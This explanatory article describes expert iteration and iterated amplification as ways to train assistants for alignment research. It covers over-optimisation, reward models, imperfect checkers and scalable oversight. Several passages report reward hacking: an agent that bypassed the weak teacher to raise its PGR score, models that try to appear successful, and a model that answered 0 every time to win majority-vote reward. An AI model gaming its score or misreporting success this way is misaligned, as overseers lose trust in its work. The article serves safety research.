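# Expert iteration and iterated amplification for training AI assistants in alignment research

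## Why AI assistants for alignment research are hard to train

Expert iteration and iterated amplification both train an AI model in rounds, each time on answers better than the model could have given directly. Researchers have proposed both as ways to build assistants for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. The main argument for such assistants is that human researchers working alone may not keep up with AI development, because AI models already help to build their successors. In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), OpenAI made training AI systems for this work one of the main parts of its plan.

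A model can learn to do good research only if something in its training distinguishes good research from bad. For much of alignment research, nobody has a reliable way to make that distinction.

### What alignment researchers do

Much of alignment research is engineering, such as writing the code that runs an experiment, fine-tuning a model, collecting its answers and reading long transcripts of its behaviour. AI models already do a lot of this. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at the AI developer Anthropic, reports in *Alignment is not solved* that during 2025 the company's model Claude took over writing almost all the research code and reading most of the transcripts.

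Designing an evaluation is harder. An evaluation is a test situation that should reveal, say, whether a model stays honest when it could gain by lying. The designer has to choose which behaviours to look for, build a situation that brings them out and decide how to interpret the response. Small mistakes can ruin the evaluation. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an AI agent that puts the words "scheming test" into a file name, which reveals to the model that it is being tested.

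Researchers also have to use judgement to decide what a result implies. For example, an experiment may show that a training technique removes deceptive answers from a small model, but that alone does not settle whether the technique would do the same for a much more capable model that does not exist yet.

### Where the training signal comes from

A training signal is the feedback a model gets during training on how good its output is, such as a label, demonstration, reward or score. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), which proposed iterated amplification, sorts tasks by where this signal can come from.

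Training is easiest when success can be checked automatically. A program can check who won a game of Go, so a model can train on any number of games without a person watching. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, notes that this signal was enough for the Go program AlphaGo Zero to learn moves that top players probably could not reliably recognise as good. Tests on experiment code work in a similar way, but only for the behaviour they cover.

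When no program can check a model's output, people provide the training signal. They can demonstrate the task, for example by writing image labels for the model to imitate, or they can rate the model's attempts, and developers then train it to produce outputs that people rate highly.

That leaves tasks that no person can perform well or judge on sight. Christiano and colleagues mention economic policy and the design of a transit system. The results eventually show whether such decisions were good, but a model cannot learn much from one result every few years. The problem is worse in alignment, because if researchers wrongly conclude that a system is safe, the outcome that would reveal their mistake is a misaligned system in use. Charlie Griffin of the UK's AI Security Institute suggests in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that alignment research may lack tasks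 whose real outcomes can safely serve as feedback.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Bowkis and colleagues, following Leike, call a task crisp if it has clear criteria of success on which experts agree. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, but models can still learn some of them. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, yet people recognise buses easily and can teach a model to do the same. The serious difficulty is with hard-to-supervise tasks, on which human judgement of the result is systematically flawed. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, so polling more of them would not have corrected the error.

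Researchers disagree about how much of alignment research is this hard to evaluate. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that a lot of it resembles normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating, and that the difficulty lies in conceptual research. Bowkis and colleagues are more pessimistic because they find judgement calls throughout tasks that look clear-cut. The two views are more compatible than they seem, because an experiment can have clean code and sound statistics, which reviewers can check, while its conclusion about future models still rests on a guess.

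Experts often disagree even about which of two research proposals is better. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers score model-written proposals and measured how often one researcher's preference matched that of colleagues. It matched 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Agreement reached 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussing them in pairs, but stayed between 42% and 59% for all other combinations of confidence and discussion. A model trained on one researcher's scores therefore learns a good deal of noise, although the disagreement does not show that experts are systematically wrong.

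### An assistant that writes experiment plans

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained a model to read a proposal for an alignment research project and write a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment, detailed enough for an engineer to carry out in about a week. They used about 300 proposals from two research fellowships. On their 0-to-100 scale, an uninformed outsider's plan would get 0, a median alignment researcher's 50, and a world-class researcher's 100.

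One could train the assistant to imitate plans that researchers have written. If those researchers are of median ability, a perfect imitator scores about 50. It also learns their shortcuts and blind spots, since the training signal doesn't mark these as faults.

Models can exceed this ceiling to some extent. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong models on labels from much weaker ones, and the strong models consistently outperformed the weak ones. Their explanation is that a strong model already has much of the relevant knowledge, and imperfect labels can be enough to draw it out. But the strong models still did much worse than when they were trained on correct labels. They did especially badly at predicting which answers people prefer, which is probably the task in the study closest to judging research.

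The alternative is to reward quality directly, through reinforcement learning. The assistant writes many plans, a grader scores them, and training makes plans like the high-scoring ones more likely. This could in principle make the assistant better than its teachers, because people can often recognise a better plan than they could write. But it requires grades faster than any panel of experts could supply them. Ye and Benton's strongest runs used on the order of 100,000 graded outputs. Developers therefore use a proxy reward, a substitute for expert judgement that is easier to obtain, often another model's score.

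In Ye and Benton's experiment, the "expert" was a model, Claude Opus 4.5. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was both the proxy grader and the model learning to write the plans. Training on the expert's scores raised the expert's average rating of the plans by 18 points. Training on the proxy grader's scores also raised the expert's rating at first, but within a few hundred training steps the assistant began to over-optimise, meaning that the proxy reward kept rising while the expert's rating fell.

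Over-optimisation is an example of Goodhart's law, which is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart first made this observation in 1975, about statistical regularities that break down once people use them for control.

Why should quality fall, though, and not just level off? Ye and Benton give a rough formula for one small training step. Let *A* be the amount by which a plan's cheap score beats the average for the same proposal, and *R* the expert's score for that plan. If the step makes each plan more or less likely in proportion to *A*, the average expert score *J* changes by about

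Δ*J* ≈ η · E[*R* · *A*],

where η is the size of the step and E is the average over the plans that the assistant currently writes. Because *A* averages out to zero, the change is positive whenever the two graders tend to prefer the same plans.

Agreement between the graders is measured on the plans the assistant currently writes, and every training step changes those plans. Once the assistant has learnt everything that both graders reward, it can gain points only through things that the cheap grader alone rewards, perhaps an impressive list of statistical tests that the experiment doesn't need. Ye and Benton found that agreement declined during training. In a parallel experiment on short stories, the expert's score sometimes fell even while agreement was still positive, so the formula errs on the side of optimism.

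*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes two ways that optimising an imperfect proxy can go wrong. In regressional Goodhart, the top scorers are partly just lucky. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes outputs out of the range in which the proxy tracked the goal. The harm depends on the grader's errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses a simple model in which the measured score *M* is true quality *G* plus an error ξ. If the errors follow a normal distribution, choosing the highest *M* does little harm, though the winners are worse than they look. If very large errors are common enough relative to very high quality, the top of the ranking fills up with plans that the grader has greatly overrated, and among those plans a higher score goes with lower quality.

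The same rise and fall also occurs outside experiment plans. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traced it using a fixed "gold" model in place of the expert, and found that larger models over-optimised about as much as smaller ones. This suggests that a more capable assistant would not avoid the problem.

To express how far a training method gets, researchers use the performance gap recovered (PGR):

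PGR = (score achieved − baseline) / (best achievable score − baseline).

Suppose the assistant scores 40 before training and the best achievable score is 58, a gap of 18 points. Ye and Benton found that training on the cheap grader, stopped at its best moment, recovered 39% of the gap. In this example that means a peak score of 47, since (47 − 40) / (58 − 40) = 7/18 ≈ 0.39. If the run continues and the score falls to 38, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is −2/18, or about −0.11. Finding the best moment to stop required expert grades, which the cheap grader was meant to save. Equal PGRs in two experiments need not mean equal success, because the baselines may differ. Burns and colleagues, who introduced the measure, set 0 at the weak supervisor's performance, whereas Ye and Benton set it at the assistant's performance before training.

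Over-optimisation can happen without any identifiable trick. When there is a trick, it is usually called reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. This can happen even on crisp tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents looked for better ways to train a strong model under a weak teacher, with PGR as their score. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct. It told the strong model to pick that answer and skipped the teacher, although the purpose was to learn from the teacher. The experimenters caught this and disqualified the entry. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that poor grading on hard-to-check tasks is also the main reason current models try to appear successful in ordinary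 use.

### Supervising a system that may know more

The wider problem, called scalable oversight, is how to supervise systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) call for supervision that remains reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance. Ye and Benton work on a milder form of the problem, in which experts could judge any single plan but not 100,000 of them.

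Cotra proposed sandwiching as a way to study the problem early. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts check the result only at the end. For experiment plans, the non-experts might be programmers with no background in alignment, and the experts might be senior alignment researchers.

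Bowman and colleagues ran a first, simplified version. Their participants answered difficult multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they had unaided. The experiment used an answer key in place of experts and did not retrain the model. The results for each task come from four people, because a fifth had done better unaided than the model and so did not count as a non-expert.

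Sandwiching also requires experts whose judgment can be trusted, and on hard-to-supervise tasks it is unclear whether even experts judge correctly. Leike reports that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite working on them for much of 2025. He remains optimistic, partly because people should still be able to read and understand the work of an assistant that is only about as good as they are.

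Expert iteration and iterated amplification start with such an assistant and use it to try to produce a better training signal. They first make the current model stronger but slower, either by searching through many of its attempts using a score or by having a person work with several copies of it. They then train the model to give the resulting answers directly, and repeat the process with the improved model.

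For experiment plans, one copy of the assistant might examine the control condition and another the statistics, while a person combines their findings into a plan that no single copy would have written. The next assistant learns to write such plans unaided. If the person and the copies all overlook the same flaw in the control condition, the plan enters the training data as a good one. The assistant that learns from it then supplies the copies for the following round, which may catch the flaw or build on it.

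## Expert iteration, in which a model trains on the best results of its own search

Unlike iterated amplification, expert iteration picks out good answers using only an external score, with no person involved. The method began with board games, where the rules determine the winner.

### The original loop

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced expert iteration using Hex, a game in which two players place stones on a grid of hexagons and each tries to connect two opposite edges. They compare the method to how people study such games, where intuition suggests a few moves to analyse and repeated analysis gradually improves the intuition.

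In their program, a neural network called the apprentice serves as intuition. It gives each legal move *a* in a position *s* a probability π(*a*|*s*). Researchers call such a rule for choosing moves a policy. The expert is a tree search, which simulates thousands of continuations of the position to find which moves tend to win.

A round starts with the apprentice playing games against itself, which supplies a set of positions. In each position the expert runs 10,000 simulations. As long as a simulation stays within the part of the game that the search has already explored, it takes the move with the highest value of

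*r*(*s*,*a*)/*n*(*s*,*a*) + *c* · √(log *n*(*s*)/*n*(*s*,*a*)) + *w* · π(*a*|*s*)/(*n*(*s*,*a*) + 1).

Here *n*(*s*) is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, *n*(*s*,*a*) is the number that continued with move *a*, and *r*(*s*,*a*) is their total reward. The first term is the move's average result so far. The second favours moves that the search has rarely tried. The third gives a bonus to moves to which the apprentice's current policy assigns high probability. The constants *c* and *w* set the weights of the second and third terms. The bonus shrinks as simulations accumulate, so a wrong guess by the apprentice wastes some simulations, but its influence fades.

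Good moves attract more simulations. The share that each move ends up with, *n*(*s*,*a*)/*n*(*s*), is thus a new distribution over moves, usually better than the one the apprentice started with. The apprentice then trains to reproduce it. If *i* numbers the rounds and *q*ᵢ is the distribution that the search returns under the guidance of policy πᵢ, the update is

πᵢ₊₁ = the policy π that minimises the average over positions of −Σₐ *q*ᵢ(*a*|*s*) · log π(*a*|*s*).

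The quantity after "positions of" is the cross-entropy between the two distributions. Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 simulations went to one move and 3,000 to another. The cross-entropy is lowest when the apprentice gives these moves probabilities of 60% and 30%, so the apprentice also learns that the second move is a decent alternative. Anthony and colleagues also trained a network on only the chosen move. It predicted the expert's choices about equally well, but its Elo rating was about 50 points lower, which corresponds to losing roughly 57% of games against the network trained on the full distribution.

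The new policy then guides the next search. In an early test, a search with a trained apprentice won 97% of its games against the same search without one, while doubling the plain search's simulations raised its win rate to only 56%. Over repeated rounds, expert iteration learned faster and reached a higher level than REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method that trains the network on the results of its own games without search. The final program was trained with no knowledge of Hex beyond the rules. It won 75% of its games against MoHex 1.0, then the latest publicly available champion program, and 59% when MoHex had ten times as many simulations.

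Anthony and colleagues name two things that limit how much a round can teach: how far the search is ahead of the policy, and how closely the new policy can match the search. AlphaGo Zero, from the AI company DeepMind, shows both at a much larger scale. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, had developed the same loop independently. Their network also outputs an estimate *v* of who will win, so their loss for one position is

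(*z* − *v*)² − Σₐ *q*(*a*) · log π(*a*) + *c*‖θ‖²,

where *z* is the actual result, +1 or −1, and the last term keeps the network's weights θ small. The program started from random moves. After three days it beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. It was better at predicting professional moves, yet AlphaGo Zero overtook it within a day, which is a clear case of the ceiling on imitation.

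A larger version trained for 40 days and reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, while its network alone reached 3,055. A player rated 200 points higher wins about three games in four, so the gap of 2,130 points shows that even after 29 million games the network had learned only part of what the search could do.

### The language-model version

A language model writing a proof or an essay doesn't choose from a small set of legal moves, so most versions of expert iteration with these models replace the tree search with repeated attempts. The model samples *k* answers to each problem, a checker marks them right or wrong, and the model trains on the right ones. The improved model then samples the next batch of answers. People often call a single round of this process "rejection-sampling fine-tuning".

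In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) write the training step as maximising the average of *r*(*x*,*y*) · log *p*(*y*|*x*), where *x* is a problem, *y* is an answer sampled from the previous round's model, *p* is the probability the new model gives that answer, and *r* is 1 if the checker marks the answer correct and 0 otherwise. Wrong answers add nothing to the average, so the step is ordinary imitation learning with the model's own correct answers as the examples.

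A model can learn from answers it could already produce, partly because it produced them only sometimes and training makes the rare success common. Practice on moderately hard problems can also bring harder ones within reach. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs automatically. They generated 5,600 inequalities in seven grades of difficulty and supplied example proofs only for an easy grade. At the hardest grade, expert iteration found six proofs, while searching without retraining found none, however many rounds it ran.

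Expert iteration only works if the problems get harder in small steps. When Polu and colleagues wrote out 327 competition-style exercises in Lean by hand, the method solved only 100 of them, which they took as a sign that the steps between problems were too large. Scores from 2022 are a poor guide to how current provers perform, but the method is still in use. *Compile to Compress* (2026) trains a Lean prover by expert iteration to repair its own failed proofs.

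If every attempt at a problem fails, the problem contributes nothing to training. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) repeatedly trained a model on the written reasoning that had led it to correct answers, but the model eventually stopped solving new problems. For problems the model failed, *STaR* therefore showed it the correct answer, had it write reasoning that led there, and trained it on that reasoning with the hint removed. This raised accuracy on a five-choice test of common sense from 68.8% to 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a model 30 times larger that had been trained to give answers directly.

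A model given the correct answer as a hint can reach it through bad reasoning. Singh and colleagues tried giving such hints in preliminary experiments and got many more solutions with correct answers but wrong reasoning, so they left hints out of their method, ReST-EM. They sampled 32 solutions to each maths problem and 64 to each programming problem, but kept at most ten per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training data. Models trained on these solutions did better than models trained on human-written ones.

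Further rounds gave mixed results. In mathematics, one round with three times the usual number of samples reached 40.3%, while two ordinary rounds reached 41% and three reached 41.9%. In programming, which had about a third as many training problems, the second round made the model worse on new problems even as its results on the training problems kept improving. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting. An alignment assistant would face the same risk, because the experiment-plan study had only about 300 proposals.

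### How it compares with reinforcement learning

To train a model against a checker, developers now mostly use reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, usually with the Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) algorithm. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one answer in eight is right, it gets a weight of about +2.6 and each wrong one gets about −0.4. Training then makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

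GRPO is similar to expert iteration. Zelikman and colleagues point out that training only on correct answers already approximates a reinforcement learning update in which failures earn zero reward. The main differences are that GRPO also learns from failures and draws new samples after every update rather than once a round.

Recent comparisons differ on how much this matters. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, started from a model that averaged 23.6% on three mathematics benchmarks. Training only on correct answers raised the average to 52.3%, or 56.1% with some technical corrections, against 56.3% for GRPO. The simpler method was ahead at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 iterations, which Xiong and colleagues attribute to a loss of variety in the model's answers. A model trained only on its successes settles on a few ways of solving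 problems, which makes searching by sampling less effective because the samples are too similar.

*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) found a much larger gap. On synthetic counting problems, GRPO reached 77.8%, while a single round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning reached 66.9%, about the same as the untrained model. Three rounds closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap, a gain not much larger than the variation from re-running the same test on another machine.

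The two results are probably compatible. Xiong and colleagues drew on roughly 860,000 problems and sampled from the current model at every iteration. Chaudhry used at most 100 problems, sampled once from the untrained model in the single-round version, and did not limit the number of answers per problem. In one of his training sets, hard problems were a third of the total but accounted for only 595 of the 7,961 answers kept. Sampling from the untrained model and keeping too many answers to easy problems could explain much of the difference in results, though Chaudhry did not test these factors separately.

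Both methods need the model to succeed occasionally. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) notes that GRPO also stalls when every answer in a group is wrong, because all the answers get the same reward and there is nothing to compare. Chaudhry also found that GRPO made the model more reliable without widening the range of problems it could solve. But the untrained model already solved 98 of the 100 test problems when given 64 attempts at each, which left almost no room for improvement in that range. Polu and colleagues' results on their hardest inequalities are better evidence that repeated training can widen the range of problems a model can solve, at least when the problems are well graded by difficulty and the checker is nearly perfect.

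### What an imperfect checker does to the training data

Most checkers make mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes false negatives, where the checker rejects a right answer, from false positives, where it accepts a wrong one. In expert iteration, a false positive does more harm because the model then trains on a mistake as if it were a success, while a false negative wastes a good sample.

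Let *p* be the chance that a single answer is right, *t* the share of right answers that the checker passes and *f* the share of wrong answers that it passes. Then

chance of at least one right answer among *k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

share of kept answers that are right = *p* · *t* / (*p* · *t* + (1 − *p*) · *f*).

Take 16 samples per problem and a checker that passes every right answer and 5% of wrong ones.

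| Chance that one answer is right | Chance of at least one right answer in 16 | Share of kept answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | over 99.9% | 95% |
| 10% | 81% | 69% |
| 1% | 15% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 2% |

The checker is equally accurate in every row, but there are more wrong answers to filter out when the success rate is lower. At a 10% success rate, 16 samples contain an average of 1.6 right answers, and 0.7 wrong ones pass the checker. At 1%, the wrong answers that pass outnumber the right ones by about five to one. More sampling doesn't improve this ratio, since a thousand attempts at the 1% problem would produce about ten right answers and some 50 wrong ones that pass. The contamination is therefore worst on the hardest problems, where the model has the most to learn.

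The results of later rounds depend on the kind of mistake the checker makes. This example assumes for simplicity that each new model reproduces the mix of answers it trained on. If the checker's errors are random, each round then multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by *t*/*f*, here 20. The model that started at 10% is right 69% of the time after one round and about 98% after two. The model that started at 1% reaches about 80% after two rounds.

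Now suppose the checker catches every error except one flaw, which it always misses and which accounts for 5% of wrong answers. After the first round, accuracy is the same as in the previous case, 69% for the model that started at 10%. But all the remaining wrong answers have the flaw, so the checker passes everything and the model stays at 69% in later rounds. The flaw has gone from 4.5% of the model's answers to 31%. For the model that started at 1%, the flaw ends up in 83% of answers.

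Research on reinforcement learning with noisy checkers supports the same conclusion. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives that, under GRPO, wrong answers die out if *t* is greater than *f* and take over if *t* is smaller, provided the checker's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. When *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) raised both rates of randomly added errors from 5% to 30%, the best unit-test score fell only from 0.892 to 0.869.

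Errors in real test suites are less evenly spread. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied suites that passed some incorrect programs and found that, on average, training did not amplify the errors. In one run, though, close to half of the leaked reward went to programs with real bugs, which were concentrated on particular tasks. The average error rate can therefore look harmless while the model is repeatedly rewarded for the same mistake on a few tasks.

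### Which alignment tasks have a checker

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes two common kinds of checker. One compares the final answer with a known correct answer, and the other executes the response, for example by running a program's tests or passing a proof to Lean. Crisp alignment tasks, such as writing experiment code or proving a theorem about a learning algorithm, can be checked in one of these ways. A numerical score such as PGR can also serve as a check, and AI agents already search for alignment methods that do well on such a score, though they aren't retrained on what they find.

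Even Lean checks only that a proof is valid, so someone still has to make sure that the formal statement means what it should. The formal version of one olympiad problem that Polu and colleagues' model solved turned out to be much weaker than the original. That slip is harmless in a competition problem, but if a theorem is supposed to show that an AI system will stay within certain limits, a proof of a weakened statement could pass every check and offer no protection.

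Researchers could also create tasks whose answers they already know. They might insert a flaw in a sound experiment plan and reward the assistant for finding it, or build a model with a hidden behaviour and ask the assistant whether the model has one. In the first task, the assistant learns to find flaws that people think to insert, which may differ from the flaws they overlook.

The second has a yes-or-no answer, so the assistant can easily be right by luck. Zelikman and colleagues warn that their method works poorly on such questions. Suppose the assistant reasons soundly in one case out of ten and otherwise guesses. Half the guesses pass, so by the formula above only about 18% of the kept reasoning is sound. Asking for the exact trigger of the hidden behaviour would be a better exercise, because a guess is much less likely to be right.

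An experiment plan has no answer key, and the only way to test it is to run the experiment. Even then, the results would not show whether a different experiment would have been more informative. Developers can instead use a learned reward model to select which plans to train on. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as one of the most widely used and least documented ways of training models on preferences. But a reward model is a proxy for plan quality, so over-optimisation is a risk here too. If the reward model does not detect an inadequate control condition, further rounds of training will not remove that flaw.

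Another substitute uses no grader. The model answers each question many times, and the most common answer counts as correct. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses this method in a training loop for mathematics. Such training can improve a model at first and then collapse, according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), because the easiest way to agree with the majority is to give the same answer every time. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small model trained this way on science questions worked out the correct result in its reasoning but then gave 0 as its final answer, whatever the question, and received full reward.

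Majority voting also needs answers short enough for several samples to match. Two 1,000-word plans are almost never identical, and a vote on a verdict about them, such as whether the experiment would detect deception, only measures which verdict the model already tends to give. If most samples rely on the same mistaken assumption about future models, the vote selects an answer based on that assumption, and the model trains on it in the next round.

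## Iterated amplification, which builds a training signal from easier questions

Expert iteration needs an external score, and nobody has a reliable one for something like an experiment plan. Iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, does not need one. It relies on a person who can split the job into smaller questions and combine the answers, even if they can't write or judge a whole plan well.

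OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the method, uses the example of defending a large computer network. Nobody can keep track of every detail, but a person can split the job into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and ways the two might interact. A person can also do very small parts of the job, such as deciding whether one line of a log file looks suspicious. The method relies on both abilities to build a training signal for large questions from the answers to small ones.

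### How the loop works

Call the person *H* and the model *X*. Christiano and colleagues write Amplifyᴴ(*X*) for *H* and several copies of *X* working together. *H* reads a question *Q* and asks a first subquestion *Q*₁, which a copy of *X* answers with *A*₁. After reading this answer *H* asks a second subquestion, and so on up to *k* subquestions, a number that the designers fix in advance. *H* then writes the final answer *A*. The exchange leaves a record

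τ = (*Q*, *Q*₁, *A*₁, …, *Q*ₖ, *A*ₖ, *A*).

Suppose *Q* is whether an experiment plan is sound. *H* might first ask which explanations the control condition rules out and then, depending on the answer, whether the sample is large enough to tell the remaining ones apart. *X* later trains to produce *A* from *Q* without the steps in between.

Each subquestion goes to a separate copy of *X*, whose only job is to answer it. In debate, a related proposal, two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, so a system that answers a subquestion is also trying to win the main argument.

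No person could go through this exchange for the millions of questions that training requires. A second model, *H*′, therefore learns to imitate the person's part. Four processes run in parallel:

1. *H* and copies of *X* answer questions drawn from a distribution *D*, and the program saves the record τ of each exchange.
2. *H*′ trains on these records to predict what *H* does at each point, which means both the subquestions and the final answer.
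3. *H*′ and copies of *X* answer many more questions from *D*, and the program saves each question with its final answer.
4. *X* trains on these pairs of questions and answers by ordinary supervised learning.

The fourth process trains *X* to maximize the average of log *p*(*A*|*Q*), where *p*(*A*|*Q*) is the probability *X* assigns to the answer *A* that Amplifyᴴ′(*X*) gives to question *Q*. Expert iteration has the same structure but uses a tree search instead of the amplified system.

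*H*′ needs far less data than *X*, because it learns only to break questions into subquestions and combine the subanswers. But *H* has to keep supplying records during training, because the subanswers change as *X* improves and *H*′ has to learn how *H* responds to the new ones.

*X* starts out answering at random, so at first its subanswers are useless and Amplifyᴴ(*X*) is no better than *H* alone. *H* can still answer some questions without help, and *X* learns to copy those answers. Using these as subanswers, *H* can answer slightly harder questions, which *X* learns next. The amplified system stays a little ahead of *X* throughout, so the training target keeps changing as *X* improves. Christiano and colleagues therefore answered the subquestions with a version of *X* averaged over about 1,000 training batches, which seemed to make training more stable in early tests.

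Some questions come with more material than a person can read, such as a hundred-page design document. *H* can often split such a question after looking at only small parts of the document, and the subquestions depend on smaller and smaller parts until each concerns a single fact. *X*, however, reads the whole document. In the experiments, *X* processed each document once and then answered many questions about it, which made training about ten times faster.

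### Where the goal comes from

Iterated amplification differs from expert iteration mainly in that the goal is implicit in how *H* splits questions and recombines the answers. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two designs for a transit system. *H* might ask which is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. To combine the answers, *H* has to make value judgements, such as how much inconvenience a saving is worth, and *X* is supposed to learn these judgements along with the facts.

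The same would happen with experiment plans. If *H* always asks about the control condition and rejects plans with an inadequate one, *X* learns to apply that standard even though nobody wrote it into a reward. Nothing else in the loop supplies the standard if *H* never asks. According to OpenAI, expert iteration reinforces an existing training signal, while iterated amplification builds one from scratch.

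The training loop is less reliable without a score. A game of Go always ends with a winner, even if both players move at random, so AlphaGo Zero's network regularly receives a correct result. In a comment on his post *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Paul Christiano agrees that AlphaGo Zero is in this sense "better-grounded" than iterated amplification and more likely to be stable. He says this was part of the reason for the 2018 experiments.

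### A worked example

One of the tasks in those experiments is easy to follow by hand. A permutation σ rearranges a set of elements, here the numbers 1 to 8:

| *x* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ(*x*) | 3 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

The question is what σ¹³(1) is, meaning the number one reaches by starting at 1 and applying σ thirteen times. *H* may look up a single value of σ and always gets the correct result. For higher powers *H* uses two rules, one for even powers and one for odd:

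σ²ᵐ(*x*) = σᵐ(σᵐ(*x*))

σ²ᵐ⁺¹(*x*) = σ(σᵐ(σᵐ(*x*)))

Since 13 = 2 · 6 + 1, *H* can find σ¹³(1) by applying σ⁶ twice and then σ once. *H* asks *X* for σ⁶(1) and gets 7, then asks for σ⁶(7) and gets 5. *H* then looks up σ(5), which is 8, so σ¹³(1) = 8.

This works only if *X* can already compute sixth powers, which it learned to do at an earlier stage of the same process. At that stage, *H* found σ⁶(1) by asking *X* for σ³(1), which is 2, and then for σ³(2), which is 7. *H* can find cubes without *X*. For example, *H* can find σ³(1) with three lookups, going from 1 to 3, then to 6, then to 2.

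| Powers that the amplified system can answer | What *X* must already be able to answer |
|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | nothing, since lookups are enough |
| 4 to 7 | powers 2 and 3 |
| 8 to 15, including σ¹³ | powers 4 to 7 |
| 16 to 31 | powers 8 to 15 |
| 32 to 63 | powers 16 to 31 |

Computing σ⁶³(1) in full takes 63 lookups, but the amplified system needs only two answers from *X* and one lookup, so no stage works through the whole calculation. Once trained, *X* gives the result in one step. The rules are used only to produce training data, and *X* may have found a method that doesn't involve halving the power.

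The choice of training questions also matters. In this example, if *D* contained only powers above 31, *X* would get no training on the squares and cubes that all the other answers depend on. Christiano and colleagues therefore drew questions equally often from each of the five rows in the table.

### What the experiments found

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five such tasks. They replaced the person with a hand-written algorithm and counted how often the training process called it.

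| Task | Question | How the algorithm splits it | Calls to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable that other variables define? | Look up the definition, ask for the two values in it, look up the result | 6,000 |
| Permutation powering | Where does an element end up after *k* steps? | Ask for half the steps, then for half again | 7,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that match a pattern? | Fill the first gap in the pattern with 0 and then with 1, add the two sums | 10,000 |
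| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of connected points that contains *x*? | Ask for a point on the way to the labelled one, then for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps separate two points in a network? | Ask for the first point on the way, then for the distance from there, add 1 | 24,000 |

Christiano and colleagues compared iterated amplification with supervised learning, in which models trained on the correct answers to the same questions. They report that iterated amplification solved all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while iterated amplification used 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question and no correct answers except the individual facts that the algorithm could look up.

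It needed about twice as much computation per question. Producing each answer took three to ten calls to *X* and *H*′, but the program could then train on that answer about ten times.

The tasks grew from 8 elements to 64 during training. The program made them harder whenever *X* predicted at least 85% of the answers in its training data. Those answers came from the amplified system, so even the decision to increase difficulty did not require the correct answers.

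The shortest-path task shows that a decomposition can be useful even if it only occasionally improves on *X*'s own answer. To find the first point on the way, the algorithm takes one suggestion from *X* and gets a second by asking again or picking a neighbouring point at random. It checks that both are neighbours, then uses *X* to choose the one closer to the destination. The result is often no better than the first suggestion, but occasionally the random point is an improvement. *X* learns from it, and later suggestions start from a better level. Christiano and colleagues argue more generally that a model can still learn from a team of ten copies of itself even if the team does only 10% better than one copy.

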